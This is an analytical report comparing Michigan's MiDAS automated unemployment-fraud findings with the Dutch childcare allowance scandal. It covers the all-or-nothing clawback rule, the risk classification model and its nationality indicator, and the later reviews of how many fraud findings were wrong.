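In February 2015, after the office had demanded the money back from most parents, officials concluded that they had no fraud case against Dadim. The sources differ on how officials decided this. The parliamentary committee describes discussions with the fiscal investigation service and the Public Prosecution Service, but the briefing papers state that nobody presented the case to a prosecutor because officials did not think they could prove an offence.

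### CAF 11: the stop and the demand for proof

Until mid-2016, the Benefits office widely used a method it called a "soft stop". The office ended the allowance from a future date, so the parent did not immediately owe anything for the preceding months. If the parent then supplied complete and correct documents, the office could resume payment.

Dutch law required the tax administration to ask for documents first and, if necessary, send a reminder. It could suspend payments if it had a concrete reason to suspect that a parent was not entitled to them, but it could end the allowance only after establishing that the parent was not entitled. Van den Berg and colleagues found that in the CAF 11 case, the tax administration ended the allowance before asking for anything and skipped both the reminder and the suspension.

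The office defended stopping payments early by pointing to the poor records, its doubts about the claims and the €2.4 million a year at stake. It also argued that stopping early kept parents from building up larger debts. It said it had not asked for documents first because parents might have used the time to forge them. The Ombudsman rejected that last argument because parents could forge documents at any stage, including after the office had stopped their payments.

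Most parents had to bring their evidence to a tax office counter in July or August, when many were abroad on holiday. They needed timesheets for the hours of care, invoices for the cost and proof that they had paid every invoice in full. One couple brought their papers to an employee who noted that they looked correct and asked colleagues to phone if anything was missing. But the Ombudsman found that the office never gave parents a second chance to supply missing documents. It told them by letter that their proof was insufficient, without identifying what was missing or for which months.

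According to the briefing papers, the office was somewhat gentler with 87 parents whom it allowed to reply in writing. Some kept their allowance until the office sent a reminder, but others lost it the day the first letter went out. The reviewers could not work out why some parents had to come to the counter while others could reply by post.

Dadim's customers could answer on time, submit every document on the list and still lose the allowance, whereas many Michigan claimants lost their cases because they did not reply.

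### How the stop created its own clawback

Stopping the allowance could itself disqualify a parent who had been entitled to it. From 20 August 2014, parents no longer received the money they needed to pay for childcare in September. The bills were often hundreds of euros a month. Parents could take their children out of care, which might mean giving up work or training, or keep them there and go into debt to the childcare agency. Dadim reported that about half of its customers had left by November.

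If a parent then could not pay for childcare from September to December, the Benefits office treated them as having failed to pay the year's full costs. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent also lost the allowance for January to August, even if they had paid every bill for those months. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that in one case the Council of State found that a family could not pay for the last four months because the allowance had suddenly stopped.

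Parents could preserve their right to an allowance after August only by applying again. The office's system rejected applications that started on 1 September, the obvious date, because it had registered that as the end date of the old claim. The office later told the Ombudsman that an application starting on 2 September would have worked, though the parents' lawyer disputed this. The office had deliberately not told parents about this option because it doubted their existing claims. It instructed staff to promise nothing and to tell callers only that it was still assessing their documents and might ask for more.

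The office also reviewed the same parents' allowances for two earlier years, 2012 and 2013, and in many cases reclaimed one or both. A family could therefore receive demands to repay three years of allowances because of an investigation into its childcare agency's records.

### The all-or-nothing rule

The Benefits office adopted the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, during its investigation of De Appelbloesem and other agencies. It asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set an allowance at zero when a parent had not paid the personal contribution. The State Advocate recommended reducing the allowance and assessing each case individually, but described the stricter reading as "arguable". The office chose the stricter reading without putting the decision to ministers, and sought approval from the courts instead. The surviving documents do not show which officials made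 the choice.

An example shows how much the choice mattered. Suppose a parent claims €12,000 in childcare costs for the year and receives €10,000 in allowance. At the final check, the parent can prove only €11,500 in payments.

| | Proportional rule | All-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costs proved | €11,500 ÷ €12,000 = 95.8% | 95.8%, which is less than the required 100% |
| Allowance the parent keeps | €10,000 × 95.8% = about €9,583 | €0 |
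| Clawback | about €417 | €10,000 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a €500 gap leads to a €10,000 debt. The tax office applied the rule to parents who had not paid their full contribution, then extended it to administrative errors. At the Dutch House of Representatives hearings, one committee member said that some parents had to repay up to 25 times their own contribution.

The same tax administration handled mistakes in tax returns very differently. Blokpoel testified that tax officials first asked whether a mistake was deliberate and usually just corrected it. He said that he and Veld found the treatment of parents "a major headache", but Wiebes told the committee that he had seen no sign of this concern in the advice he received.

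Weekers could have chosen a milder approach. In October 2012, his officials warned him that full clawbacks would cost each of De Appelbloesem's customers about a year's salary, and suggested leaving alone the years already settled. Weekers wanted to be even more lenient and collect only the contributions parents had not paid. He agreed to a plan for this on 17 December. Two days later, the Council of State upheld the strict reading in another parent's case. His officials then advised him to reclaim everything, and he agreed in February 2013.

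The clawbacks began in June. Parents who wrote to Asscher about the case, or had others write for them, faced demands ranging from just over €8,000 to more than €30,000. Asscher replied that he could not intervene in individual cases.

### Collecting the debt

A parent who could not repay at once could ask for a personal repayment plan, and the tax administration then set a monthly amount the family could afford. After two years, the parent no longer had to make payments, but for another three years the administration could deduct any remaining debt from the family's benefits and income tax rebates, a method called set-off.

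The intent or gross negligence label ruled out such a plan. The parent then had to repay the debt in 24 equal instalments, which would be about €417 a month for the hypothetical €10,000 debt. Each instalment would be as large as the entire clawback under the proportional rule.

If a parent missed payments, the administration could seize the family's car or force the sale of its home. The label also generally removed the time limit on collection and could prevent a family from getting debt counselling. In February 2018, officials told state secretary Menno Snel, who had taken office the previous autumn, that labelled families could live on the minimum income for many years.

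Set-off could also stop a parent from qualifying for the current year's allowance. Parents had to pay their childcare bills in full to keep the allowance, and they might not be able to if the administration deducted an old debt from it. After the Ombudsman raised the problem in 2018, the administration began telling parents that it could stop deducting old debts from their childcare allowance.

### The intent or gross negligence label

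Between 2012 and 2019, officials applied the label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. According to memoranda that Snel received in late 2019, officials had rejected about two-thirds of requests for personal repayment plans on these grounds, often without a second official looking at the case. A common reason was that the parent had reported too late that the childcare had ended. Late reporting is weak evidence of an intent to defraud, since the parent may have been careless or busy.

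The size of the debt also mattered. According to *Versnellingsmaatregelen TG-304*, an internal memo of the tax administration (Belastingdienst) dated 9 February 2016, if a parent who asked for a personal plan owed more than €1,500 in childcare allowance, staff assessed whether the debt resulted from intent or gross negligence. Exceeding the threshold did not automatically lead to such a finding, because an official still had to judge the case.

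The memo proposed removing that judgement. About 7,000 requests were waiting, and management wanted to clear them quickly. Under the proposal, staff would label every parent with a childcare debt of more than €3,000 for a single year "without further check". Parents with smaller debts would get a plan based on what they could afford. For other benefits, staff would apply the label automatically once the total reached €5,000. The only check left in childcare cases would be whether the parent had used De Appelbloesem or another agency, De Parel, whose customers were exempt.

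Staff would no longer investigate why a debt had arisen. Every labelled parent would receive the same paragraph, which blamed the debt on gross carelessness and a failure to report changes in time. The memo's author expected more parents to object, so chose milder wording. The author also expected each employee assessing intent and gross negligence to handle three times as many cases, and the backlog to be gone in six weeks.

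It is unclear whether the tax administration ever applied the €3,000 rule. The memo is marked version 0.1, and the Dutch House of Representatives committee still did not know what had happened to the proposal when it reported in December 2020. The documents therefore establish that the threshold for an assessment in early 2016 was €1,500, but they show €3,000 only as a proposed threshold for an automatic label.

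The proposal would have treated a large debt as proof of intent, much as MiDAS treated a missed deadline. But the all-or-nothing rule produced large debts from small errors. In the invented example, a €500 gap in the paperwork would leave the parent owing €10,000 under that rule. Under the existing practice, staff would assess whether a debt that size warranted the label, while the proposal would have applied the label automatically. Under a proportional rule, the parent would owe €417, too little for staff to consider the label.

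## How much of each scheme was decided by a machine?

A machine decided more in Michigan than in the Netherlands. Both affairs are often described as an algorithm punishing people before any human had looked, which is nearly right for Michigan but a poor description of the Dutch affair. In Michigan, an employee had often opened the case, but MiDAS then applied the rules and issued the finding. In the Netherlands, a self-learning model picked out some of the applications that staff checked, but officials made every decision to cut or reclaim an allowance, and they targeted many parents without using the model at all.

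### Michigan: what the case files recorded

Patti Jo Cahoo and four other claimants sued the contractors FAST and CSG, which told the court that auto-adjudication was a "myth". The contractors argued that UIA examiners had decided at least four of the five cases and that Khadija Cole could not prove MiDAS had decided hers. They also said the software had automated only a "purely ministerial" step and contained no artificial intelligence.

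Part of this claim can be checked, because MiDAS recorded who or what moved each case through stages such as "opened", "pending fact finding", "determination issued" and "issue closed". A username meant that an employee had changed the stage, and "batch" meant that MiDAS had changed it automatically. Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan went through the five files in his December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

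| Claimant | Who opened the case | Who moved it to a decision | View of the UIA's witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahoo | An examiner | Unclear | Examiners were involved, but the witness had not seen the screen listing the stages |
| Mendyk | An employee | "Batch", within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. | An examiner decided |
| Cole | Employees | "Batch", within seconds | No opinion |
| Davison | An employee | Employees | An examiner decided |
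| Pak | An employee, who also typed in his old handwritten answers | "Batch", about four hours later | None given in the ruling |

Kristen Mendyk's file is the hardest to reconcile with the contractors' account. The findings were made in a few seconds, late in the evening, which is too little time for a person to have weighed her case. The UIA's witness still attributed them to an examiner and did not address the "batch" entries.

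The contractors had a better argument in Michelle Davison's case, where "batch" appears beside only one entry, for an earlier stage, and employees' names appear beside all the others. An employee had also opened each of the five cases, so it is too strong to say that no human was involved. But an employee could open a case without deciding whether the claimant had committed fraud.

Lawson thought the contractors had missed the point, because the claimants were complaining about MiDAS's rigid rules and had never alleged that it was sophisticated. He called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Staff and software applied the same logic trees, so an employee handling an unanswered questionnaire reached the same result as the overnight run. Lawson added that even if staff had handled every step, the claimants would still have lost benefits without adequate notice or a chance to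 respond.

This answer is convincing because an examiner who has to follow the tree cannot reject its result. Hyon Pak's case fits it less well. He had answered three of the UIA's five questionnaires and ignored the last two because he thought they were duplicates.

Lawson was deciding only whether the claimants could sue, and five files are too few to show how often MiDAS acted alone. The UIA's conduct is better evidence that auto-adjudication was real. In September 2015, a U.S. Department of Labor administrator warned the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that automated systems were not allowed to make fraud determinations. According to the March 2021 opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, she replied that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no substantive limit on auto-adjudication. She defended the practice without denying that the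 agency used it, and she had already ordered her staff to switch it off around August.

A federal appeals court also treated auto-adjudication as a fact in 2023, when it ruled for the agency's supervisors on other grounds. The agency had wanted software that could auto-adjudicate as much of the claims process as possible, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

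### How the Dutch model chose applications

The Dutch risk classification model selected new or changed applications for staff to check by hand, and did not make findings itself. The Benefits office ran it once a month from April 2013 to November 2019, before paying out. It covered childcare allowance and rent allowance. The office hoped to catch errors before it overpaid, and so spare people large clawbacks later.

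Alexandra van Huffelen, then state secretary for benefits, explained the model to parliament in a letter dated 26 November 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*). Staff built the model in 2013 from thousands of earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. They also supplied a list of indicators, which were facts about the applicant or the claim that might help tell the two groups apart. The software looked for statistical patterns and gave more weight to the indicators that separated the groups best. For instance, if errors were more common when a family lived far from its childcare, the model might set a threshold at 10 kilometres and raise the score of anyone beyond it.

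Each application received a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 percent scored below 0.2. Each month, the office selected the highest-scoring applications, up to the number its staff could handle. It excluded some applications, such as those already under objection. An applicant's chance of selection therefore depended on their own score, other applicants' scores, and how many staff were free.

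The indicators for childcare allowance included income, existing benefit debts, whether the applicant had a partner, the number and ages of the children, and the type of care. They also included the size of the personal contribution, because officials had found more errors among parents who paid a small one. Parents on low incomes generally pay the smallest contributions, so this indicator probably also picked out poorer families. Some indicators for rent allowance were cruder. One was whether the rent was divisible by ten, probably because a round number suggested that the applicant had not copied it from the lease.

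The model's inputs also included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Van Huffelen attributed this to the Bulgarian fraud and to staff's experience that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. Applicants with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score, though by less each year as the model received more examples of correct applications from non-Dutch applicants. The office removed the indicator for childcare allowance in October 2018 and for rent allowance after April 2019.

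*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis that Van Huffelen's successor, Aukje de Vries, sent to parliament in April 2022, compares the people whose applications staff checked after selection with everyone receiving the allowance. It uses one monthly run from the middle of each year between 2015 and 2019. The childcare figures are:

| | Selected applicants | All recipients |
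|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Average income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

The last row comes from another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number. This number identifies the person in government records, and the office used its age to estimate how long they had been in the Netherlands. The model could therefore still pick out recent immigrants without using nationality.

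People without Dutch nationality made up 21 percent of the selected group but only 4 percent of all recipients. Single parents made up 77 percent of the selected group but only 14 percent of recipients. These figures do not show how much the nationality indicator contributed, because the indicators affected one another and their weights kept changing. Part of the pattern arose because families on low incomes receive the largest allowances. In her November letter, Van Huffelen had accepted that bias might explain some of the rest.

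### What officials did with a selected case

The official who received a selected application could not see its score or the reasons for it. But the consultancy PwC found in *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) that officials knew these applications had scored high. They first judged for themselves whether an application looked risky, and could approve it without further investigation. Several employees told PwC that colleagues might have searched the documents especially hard for something to confirm the high score.

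When officials did investigate, they usually asked the applicant for proof. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment. People who already received an allowance kept getting the old amount while they waited for any increase they had requested. These delays were milder than the suspension of benefits described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's report on the model. Even so, Van Huffelen acknowledged that they could cause financial difficulties, and that officials wrongly reduced allowances when applicants did not send their documents or the office failed to record them properly.

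PwC counted what happened to the applications that the model selected between 2014 and 2019:

| | Childcare allowance | Rent allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Investigated | 20,650 | 55,572 |
| Allowance reduced | 16,336 | 45,255 |
| Allowance increased | 1,814 | 4,115 |
| Applicant later entered in the FSV fraud register | 1,208 | 515 |
| Intent or gross negligence label later applied | 2,751 | 599 |

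Officials used some judgment in handling the childcare applications the model selected. They left about a fifth uninvestigated, reduced the allowance in 63 percent of cases and increased it in 7 percent. PwC concluded that, across both allowances, the checks had spared more than 60,000 people from repaying money later.

That conclusion assumes the reductions were correct. Until October 2019, staff judged the childcare applications under the all-or-nothing rule. Van Huffelen wrote in a second letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) of 8 December, that people the model selected were more likely to face a large correction because staff applied the law so strictly. Many of the 16,336 reductions may therefore have been out of proportion to the error, and some may have involved no error by the parent.

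The office also fed the results of these checks back into the model as new examples of correct and incorrect applications. A claim that an official rejected over a trivial gap in the paperwork became an example of an incorrect application, and the model could then give similar parents higher scores. The office also added some randomly chosen applications, which would have reduced this effect, but officials judged those by the same strict rules.

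About 11 percent of the selected childcare applications were followed by an intent or gross negligence label, compared with less than 1 percent of the selected rent applications. This difference is not visible in PwC's combined figure of 4 percent. PwC could not tell whether the labelled debts arose from the model's selection or from something else.

The Benefits office commissioned the study from PwC, which relied on the information it received without auditing it. PwC's researchers read about 2,300 documents, interviewed 56 employees and used earlier searches of 46 shared mailboxes, but did not search individual employees' email. PwC designed the data analysis, and staff of the Benefits office and the tax administration wrote and ran the queries. The study examined how the office used the scores, not how the model produced them.

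### Scores in the group investigations

Van Huffelen wrongly told parliament on 8 December 2021 that the CAF investigations had not used the model. Four months later, the government acknowledged in an analysis that a screening team had added risk scores to its assessments of tips about organised abuse.

PwC found scores in 41 of the 79 surviving summaries that the team wrote between 2016 and 2019. They covered more than 9,000 people, but the scores helped persuade officials to open an investigation in only three cases. In one, officials gave the scores as a reason for investigating 41 people, and stopped at least one allowance for 15 of them. In the other two, a high score was one of six criteria for choosing whom to examine from a group of 2,220. A person had to meet at least two of the criteria, and officials investigated 130 people.

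The office also used the scores to choose addresses for joint inspections with municipalities and other agencies. It put forward 107 addresses at least partly because of a score, and in 11 of those cases someone's allowance was later changed.

These numbers are small but probably incomplete. Employees could ask colleagues for scores informally, and usually got them, but nobody recorded these requests. The office refused requests from outside.

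### The FSV blacklist

FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*) was the tax administration's register of suspected fraud, widely known as its blacklist. It was separate from the model, and people decided whom to put on it. Van Huffelen explained in her December letter that an employee at the Benefits office read the incoming fraud tips and chose which to enter. Officials often began assessing a tip from its FSV entry.

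About half of the benefit recipients in FSV were also on a "watch list". An employee added them by hand, and the Ministerie van Financiën could not explain why some people were on it and others were not. For a long time afterwards, staff checked every application these people made and every change they reported. Each check exposed them again to the strict reading of the law and a possible clawback.

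FSV and the model were not automatically connected, but they influenced each other. When staff built the model in 2013, they took some of their examples from cases in FSV's predecessor. Later they used the results of checks on people on the watch list. An employee's unexplained suspicion could therefore lead to repeated checks, and the results of those checks could affect the model's scores for strangers.

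### What the data protection authority found

The Benefits office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Its management shut the model down permanently in July 2020 after concluding that it did not comply with European data protection law. The office had not properly described the privacy risks or the measures to reduce them, and it did not adopt the required assessment of those risks until March 2021.

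Also in July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which enforces privacy law, reported that the office's use of nationality in the model up to October 2018 had been unlawful and discriminatory. The office had not needed the information, since less intrusive methods were available.

The authority also objected to searches that officials made themselves. Amnesty International recounts an example from the authority's report in which a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. The discrimination came from an official's decision to search a database by nationality and did not require a self-learning model.

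In December 2021, the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for how it handled nationality data in the model and elsewhere. In April 2022, it fined the administration another €3.7 million over FSV, which had no legal basis and contained incorrect and outdated information.

### Was the Dutch affair an algorithm scandal?

Amnesty calls the model "discrimination by design". It argues that the tax administration assumed a link between ethnicity and fraud by treating people without Dutch nationality as a higher risk, and that this amounted to racial profiling. Amnesty also objects to the secrecy, because officials could not see why an application had scored high, so parents could not find out or challenge the reason. Amnesty wants the government to ban self-learning algorithms from decisions that affect people's rights.

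The government replied that asking whether someone was Dutch did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty was right to reject this, because a "no" raised the applicant's risk score, even though the model treated all non-Dutch nationalities alike.

Amnesty called the model a "small but important" part of the affair. The parliamentary inquiries put more weight on the harsh law, the pursuit of whole groups and the way the tax administration collected debts. The dates support the inquiries' view, since the Benefits office adopted the all-or-nothing rule and began investigating De Appelbloesem in 2009, four years before it had the model. CAF 11 started from a health service's reports, and officials, not the model, applied the "intent or gross negligence" label.

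The model influenced whom the office scrutinized, and it disproportionately selected single parents, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. The law and the collection policy determined how much an error cost them. The office removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018, but the selected parents still faced the all-or-nothing rule for another year. If the office had instead dropped the rule and kept the nationality indicator, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but families would no longer have lost their whole allowance over a small gap in the paperwork.

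Nobody knows how many of the affected parents came under suspicion because of the model. PwC counted applications, so the same person could appear more than once. Neither PwC nor the government's 2022 analysis compared the selected applicants with the parents who later sought compensation. Records are missing for 2013 and for the informal requests for scores.

The figures allow a rough upper limit on the model's share of one group, the 25,000 to 35,000 people with an intent or gross negligence label. PwC found the label on 3,350 applications that the model had selected for checks, including rent allowance applications. Even if all those labels resulted from the selection and each belonged to a different person, the model's monthly selections would account for about 10 to 13 percent of the people labelled.

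## How many of the fraud findings were wrong?

The UIA eventually reversed about 70 percent of the fraud findings it reviewed from the period when MiDAS decided cases automatically. The better-known 93 percent figure comes from an earlier review of fewer cases. The Netherlands has no overall figure, but officials admitted they had found fraud in only 27 of about 230 families in the CAF 11 case.

### The 93 percent review

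Late in 2016, the UIA reviewed 22,427 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Both that article and Michigan Public's *State review* give a total of 53,633 fraud findings for the period, so the agency had checked about two-fifths of them.

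Michigan's 93 percent error rate applied to auto-adjudicated cases, the Associated Press (2017) reported. These cases were not a random sample, and mistakes were likely to be most common among them.

Later writers often left out that limit. Rachael Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* gives MiDAS a 93 percent error rate across more than 60,000 fraud determinations. That would make about 56,000 of them wrong, some 12,000 more than the UIA ever reversed. Press reports in early 2017 that MiDAS had falsely accused at least 20,000 people probably also came from this review. If so, the figure counts each reversed finding as a separate person, although some people had several.

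Sources also disagree about who carried out the review. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a summary of a 2019 appeals court ruling, attributes the finding of a very high error rate to Michigan's Auditor General. But reports from the time describe a review by the state, and Michigan Building Trades specifies that the UIA did it together with the U.S. Department of Labor. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, had asked for it. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the UIA said that it had reviewed more than 20,000 automated cases in 2016.

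The Michigan Auditor General released its audit, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)*, in February 2016, months before the UIA finished its review. The audit's best-known result was that judges had upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings that claimants appealed. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) restated this as a "92% error rate" in the same month that the 93 percent figure was in the news. People could easily have mistaken the two numbers for the same finding because they are so close.

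### The final tally

In January 2017, the UIA announced that it was reviewing the remaining 30,000 or so cases. MiDAS had flagged these as possible fraud, but staff had later become involved and contacted the claimants, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The agency had already reviewed about 7,000 of them, and a lawsuit settlement the next month committed it to a review.

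By May it had reviewed 14,454 cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent. Findings that involved staff were therefore reversed far less often. This does not prove that the staff prevented errors, because they used the same logic trees as the software and may have handled different kinds of cases.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished its review in August 2017 and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which gives only percentages for the reversals. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives the total.

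| How the UIA had handled the case | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program resolved it | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Computer program started it, then an investigator took over | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 43,928 | 70% |

The two approximate figures add up to slightly more than 43,928 because the agency rounded its percentages.

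These totals leave out 4,955 fraud cases that claimants had already settled through appeals. Adding them brings the number of fraud findings to 67,739. The overall share reversed is between 65 percent, if judges upheld every appealed finding, and 72 percent, if they upheld none.

The share of accused people who had a finding reversed was probably higher than the share of findings reversed. The UIA counted 49,910 people in these cases, and nearly 40,000 residents had fraud findings reversed, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). If both counts cover the same cases, almost four in five of the people accused had at least one finding reversed.

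The number of automated cases nearly doubled between the two reviews, from 22,427 to 40,195, and the UIA did not explain why in its August announcement. If the larger group included all the 2016 cases, the UIA reversed about three-quarters of the added ones. The drop in the reversal rate from 93 to 85 percent would then come from the added cases rather than from new decisions about the original ones.

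In court, the UIA estimated that about 14.8 percent of cases had potentially resulted from auto-adjudication, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020), in which Judge Lawson refused to let the five claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected. That would be roughly 10,000 cases, a quarter of the number that the agency had described as resolved by computer program. The agency may have counted only cases that no employee had touched at any stage. The overall reversal rate of 70 percent is the same however these cases are classified.

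### What the UIA counted as wrong

When the UIA reversed a fraud finding for lack of proven intent, the claimant might still have received too much money. For example, reversing the fraud finding against Patti Jo Cahoo would cancel her $28,380 penalty but would not settle whether she owed the $7,095 overpayment.

In August 2017, the UIA maintained that most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Its May announcement gives a more detailed breakdown, though only for the 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement:

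| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals | Was there an overpayment? |
|---|---|---|
| UIA had averaged the claimant's wages over a quarter | 72% | Unproved for the weeks in question |
| UIA reached the claimant and obtained new information | 15% | Possibly |
| UIA had received information after its original decision | 7.5% | Possibly |
| UIA found no overpayment | 5% | No |
| Hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% | Undecided |

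At least 5 percent of these people had been paid correctly. The much larger group of cases based on averaged wages came from income spreading, a method the U.S. Department of Labor disallowed. Without it, the UIA often had no evidence that a claimant had earned anything in a particular week, so it could prove neither the overpayment nor the fraud. The agency's statement that most people had been overpaid may be true of the automated cases, but it does not describe this group well.

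During the review, the UIA reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which employers often failed to do. This probably cleared some people who had lied about their earnings. But the agency had the burden of proving fraud, and it had penalised these people without the evidence it needed. MiDAS had treated a claimant's failure to respond as proof of fraud.

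The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a claimant's failure to answer the questionnaire, and they did not have to establish that the claimant was honest. This helps explain the high reversal rate for automated cases. When Labor Department officials examined a set of fraud cases in 2015, they found that MiDAS had decided most of them because the claimant had not returned the questionnaire.

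Kristen Mendyk's case shows that a later decision may reveal little about what a claimant intended. She maintained that she had misreported her wages by mistake. The UIA reconsidered her case in October 2016, following the Labor Department's review, and mailed a new decision that came back as undeliverable. Six months later, during her bankruptcy, she signed a settlement in which she admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. The agency had originally claimed an overpayment of $9,355, before any penalty, so she had a financial reason to sign whether or not she had lied.

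Some of the findings that the UIA upheld may also have been wrong. The agency was reviewing its own work, in many cases without new information from the claimant. Its reversal rate is best read as the share of findings it was no longer willing to defend.

### Why appeals give a different figure

Judges upheld the UIA in 8 percent of fraud appeals. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*, which takes its figures from Levin's letter to the governor, reports that 64 percent of the appeals ended in a reversal or dismissal and that judges sent another 22 percent back to the agency for review. Judges probably modified the decision in the remaining 6 percent. The share of appeals that claimants clearly won was therefore closer to two-thirds than to 92 percent, which includes the cases sent back to the agency.

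Judges also sided with the UIA in only 21 percent of appeals that did not involve fraud, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The agency's poor record in the fraud cases may therefore partly reflect how it prepared and defended its decisions generally. The UIA has published a more favorable figure, reporting that judges reversed or modified 41 percent of all its decisions in the year to September 2016. That figure cannot be compared directly with the audit's 8 percent because it covers a later period and every kind of dispute, and leaves out dismissals and cases sent back.

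Claimants appealed only about 7 percent of the 67,739 fraud findings, and those cases were unusual. To appeal, a claimant had to learn of the finding, act within 30 days and think the case worth the trouble. People who knew they had lied had less reason to appeal, so errors would be more common among appealed findings than among all findings. Claimants could also bring documents and explain themselves at a hearing, so a judge often knew more than the agency had when it decided.

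But the selection also made the fraud findings look more accurate. The Auditor General found that many people had never been notified, according to Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin*. These claimants were unlikely to answer the questionnaire or appeal in time, so the selection tended to leave out their cases, which were among the agency's weakest.

The 2016 and 2017 review is the better measure because it covered the people who had not appealed. According to Levin, until the autumn of 2015 the UIA had reconsidered only a small part of its findings, and only where someone had appealed. Appeals therefore gave no information about the other 93 percent of cases, in which the agency later reversed 70 percent of its findings.

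### The outcome of CAF 11

The clearest Dutch figure concerns customers of the childminding agency Dadim. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) puts the number of families at 230 and reports that officials admitted in 2018 that only 27 cases, about 12 percent, involved fraud.

The percentage depends on which parents are included. The 27 cases would be 9 percent of the Benefits office's full list of about 302 parents. On either count, officials found no fraud in roughly nine out of ten families.

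This was almost the reverse of Hans Blokpoel's estimate that 80 percent of a typical group were "bad". He may have meant parents with any kind of error, not only fraudsters. But the office stopped everyone's allowance, so more than 200 families lost theirs because of its mistake about the group.

The 27 cases are only a rough measure of fraud. They come from the authority that had accused the parents, and it had no formal fraud determination like Michigan's that a reviewer could confirm or reverse. A parent who had not committed fraud could still owe money, because the yearly settlement also produced ordinary clawbacks.

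Compensation doesn't show that a parent was innocent either. By the end of 2019, 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received it. If the 27 fraud cases were all among those 287 parents, at least 20 of them were compensated. The government was paying for the way it had treated the group, and a parent who had cheated could still have lost an allowance without a proper chance to respond.

### Why there is no overall Dutch error rate

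Michigan could calculate an error rate because the UIA had issued one kind of finding, kept a record of each, and later checked them against one legal test. The Dutch authorities stopped allowances, reduced them, demanded repayment and refused affordable repayment plans. One family could face all four decisions, and each could be right or wrong for a different reason.

The label "intent or gross negligence" is the closest Dutch equivalent of a Michigan fraud finding, because it rested on a judgement about the parent's state of mind. But the number of parents labelled does not show how many deserved it. To calculate an error rate, a reviewer would have to reopen the files and look for evidence that each parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

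The number of wrong clawbacks also depends on which version of the law the reviewer applies. The €10,000 clawback from the parent in the example, who had a €500 gap in proof, was correct under the case law the Council of State followed until October 2019. After the court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, the same clawback was about €9,583 too high. A review of the same files could therefore find very few errors under the old case law and many under the new.

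A count of right and wrong decisions also doesn't show the size of the mistake. The parent in that example did owe about €417, so counting the decision as right would hide almost all of the harm, but counting it as wrong would group this parent with those who owed nothing. It would be more useful to measure how much the office reclaimed beyond what a proportional rule allowed.

Poor records also make it hard to count the wrong findings. The Dutch House of Representatives committee found inadequate information systems in every ministry it examined, and even its reconstruction of what ministers had known appeared to be incomplete. It concluded that the tax administration's accusations against parents were "mostly wrongly" made. That judgement deserves weight because it followed testimony under oath and a search of official documents. But the committee was investigating what ministers and senior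 officials had known and done. It did not review the parents' files one by one, so its conclusion cannot be converted into a percentage.

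## Why did Michigan's appeals and complaints take almost two years to stop the system?

Most of the accused never appealed, and when someone did win, the UIA corrected only that case. Administrative judges were blaming MiDAS for false fraud findings within seven months of its launch, but the agency kept auto-adjudication running until 7 August 2015. It stopped only after outsiders had counted the findings, sued and attracted press attention, and it did not publicly admit how often it had been wrong until December 2016.

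The 2014 entries in this table come from hearing decisions and consultants' reports that the *Detroit Free Press* obtained and Government Technology republished.

| Date | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | An administrative judge | Blames a "glitch" in MiDAS for a false fraud finding |
| May 2014 | CSG, the UIA's consultant | Reports that documents behind old cases are often missing |
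| July 2014 | Another judge | Rules that MiDAS could not read the information gathered in a case |
| September 2014 | CSG | Reports that the scanning software is not fully integrated with MiDAS |
| April 2015 | Claimants, a union and a legal advocacy group | Sue in federal court |
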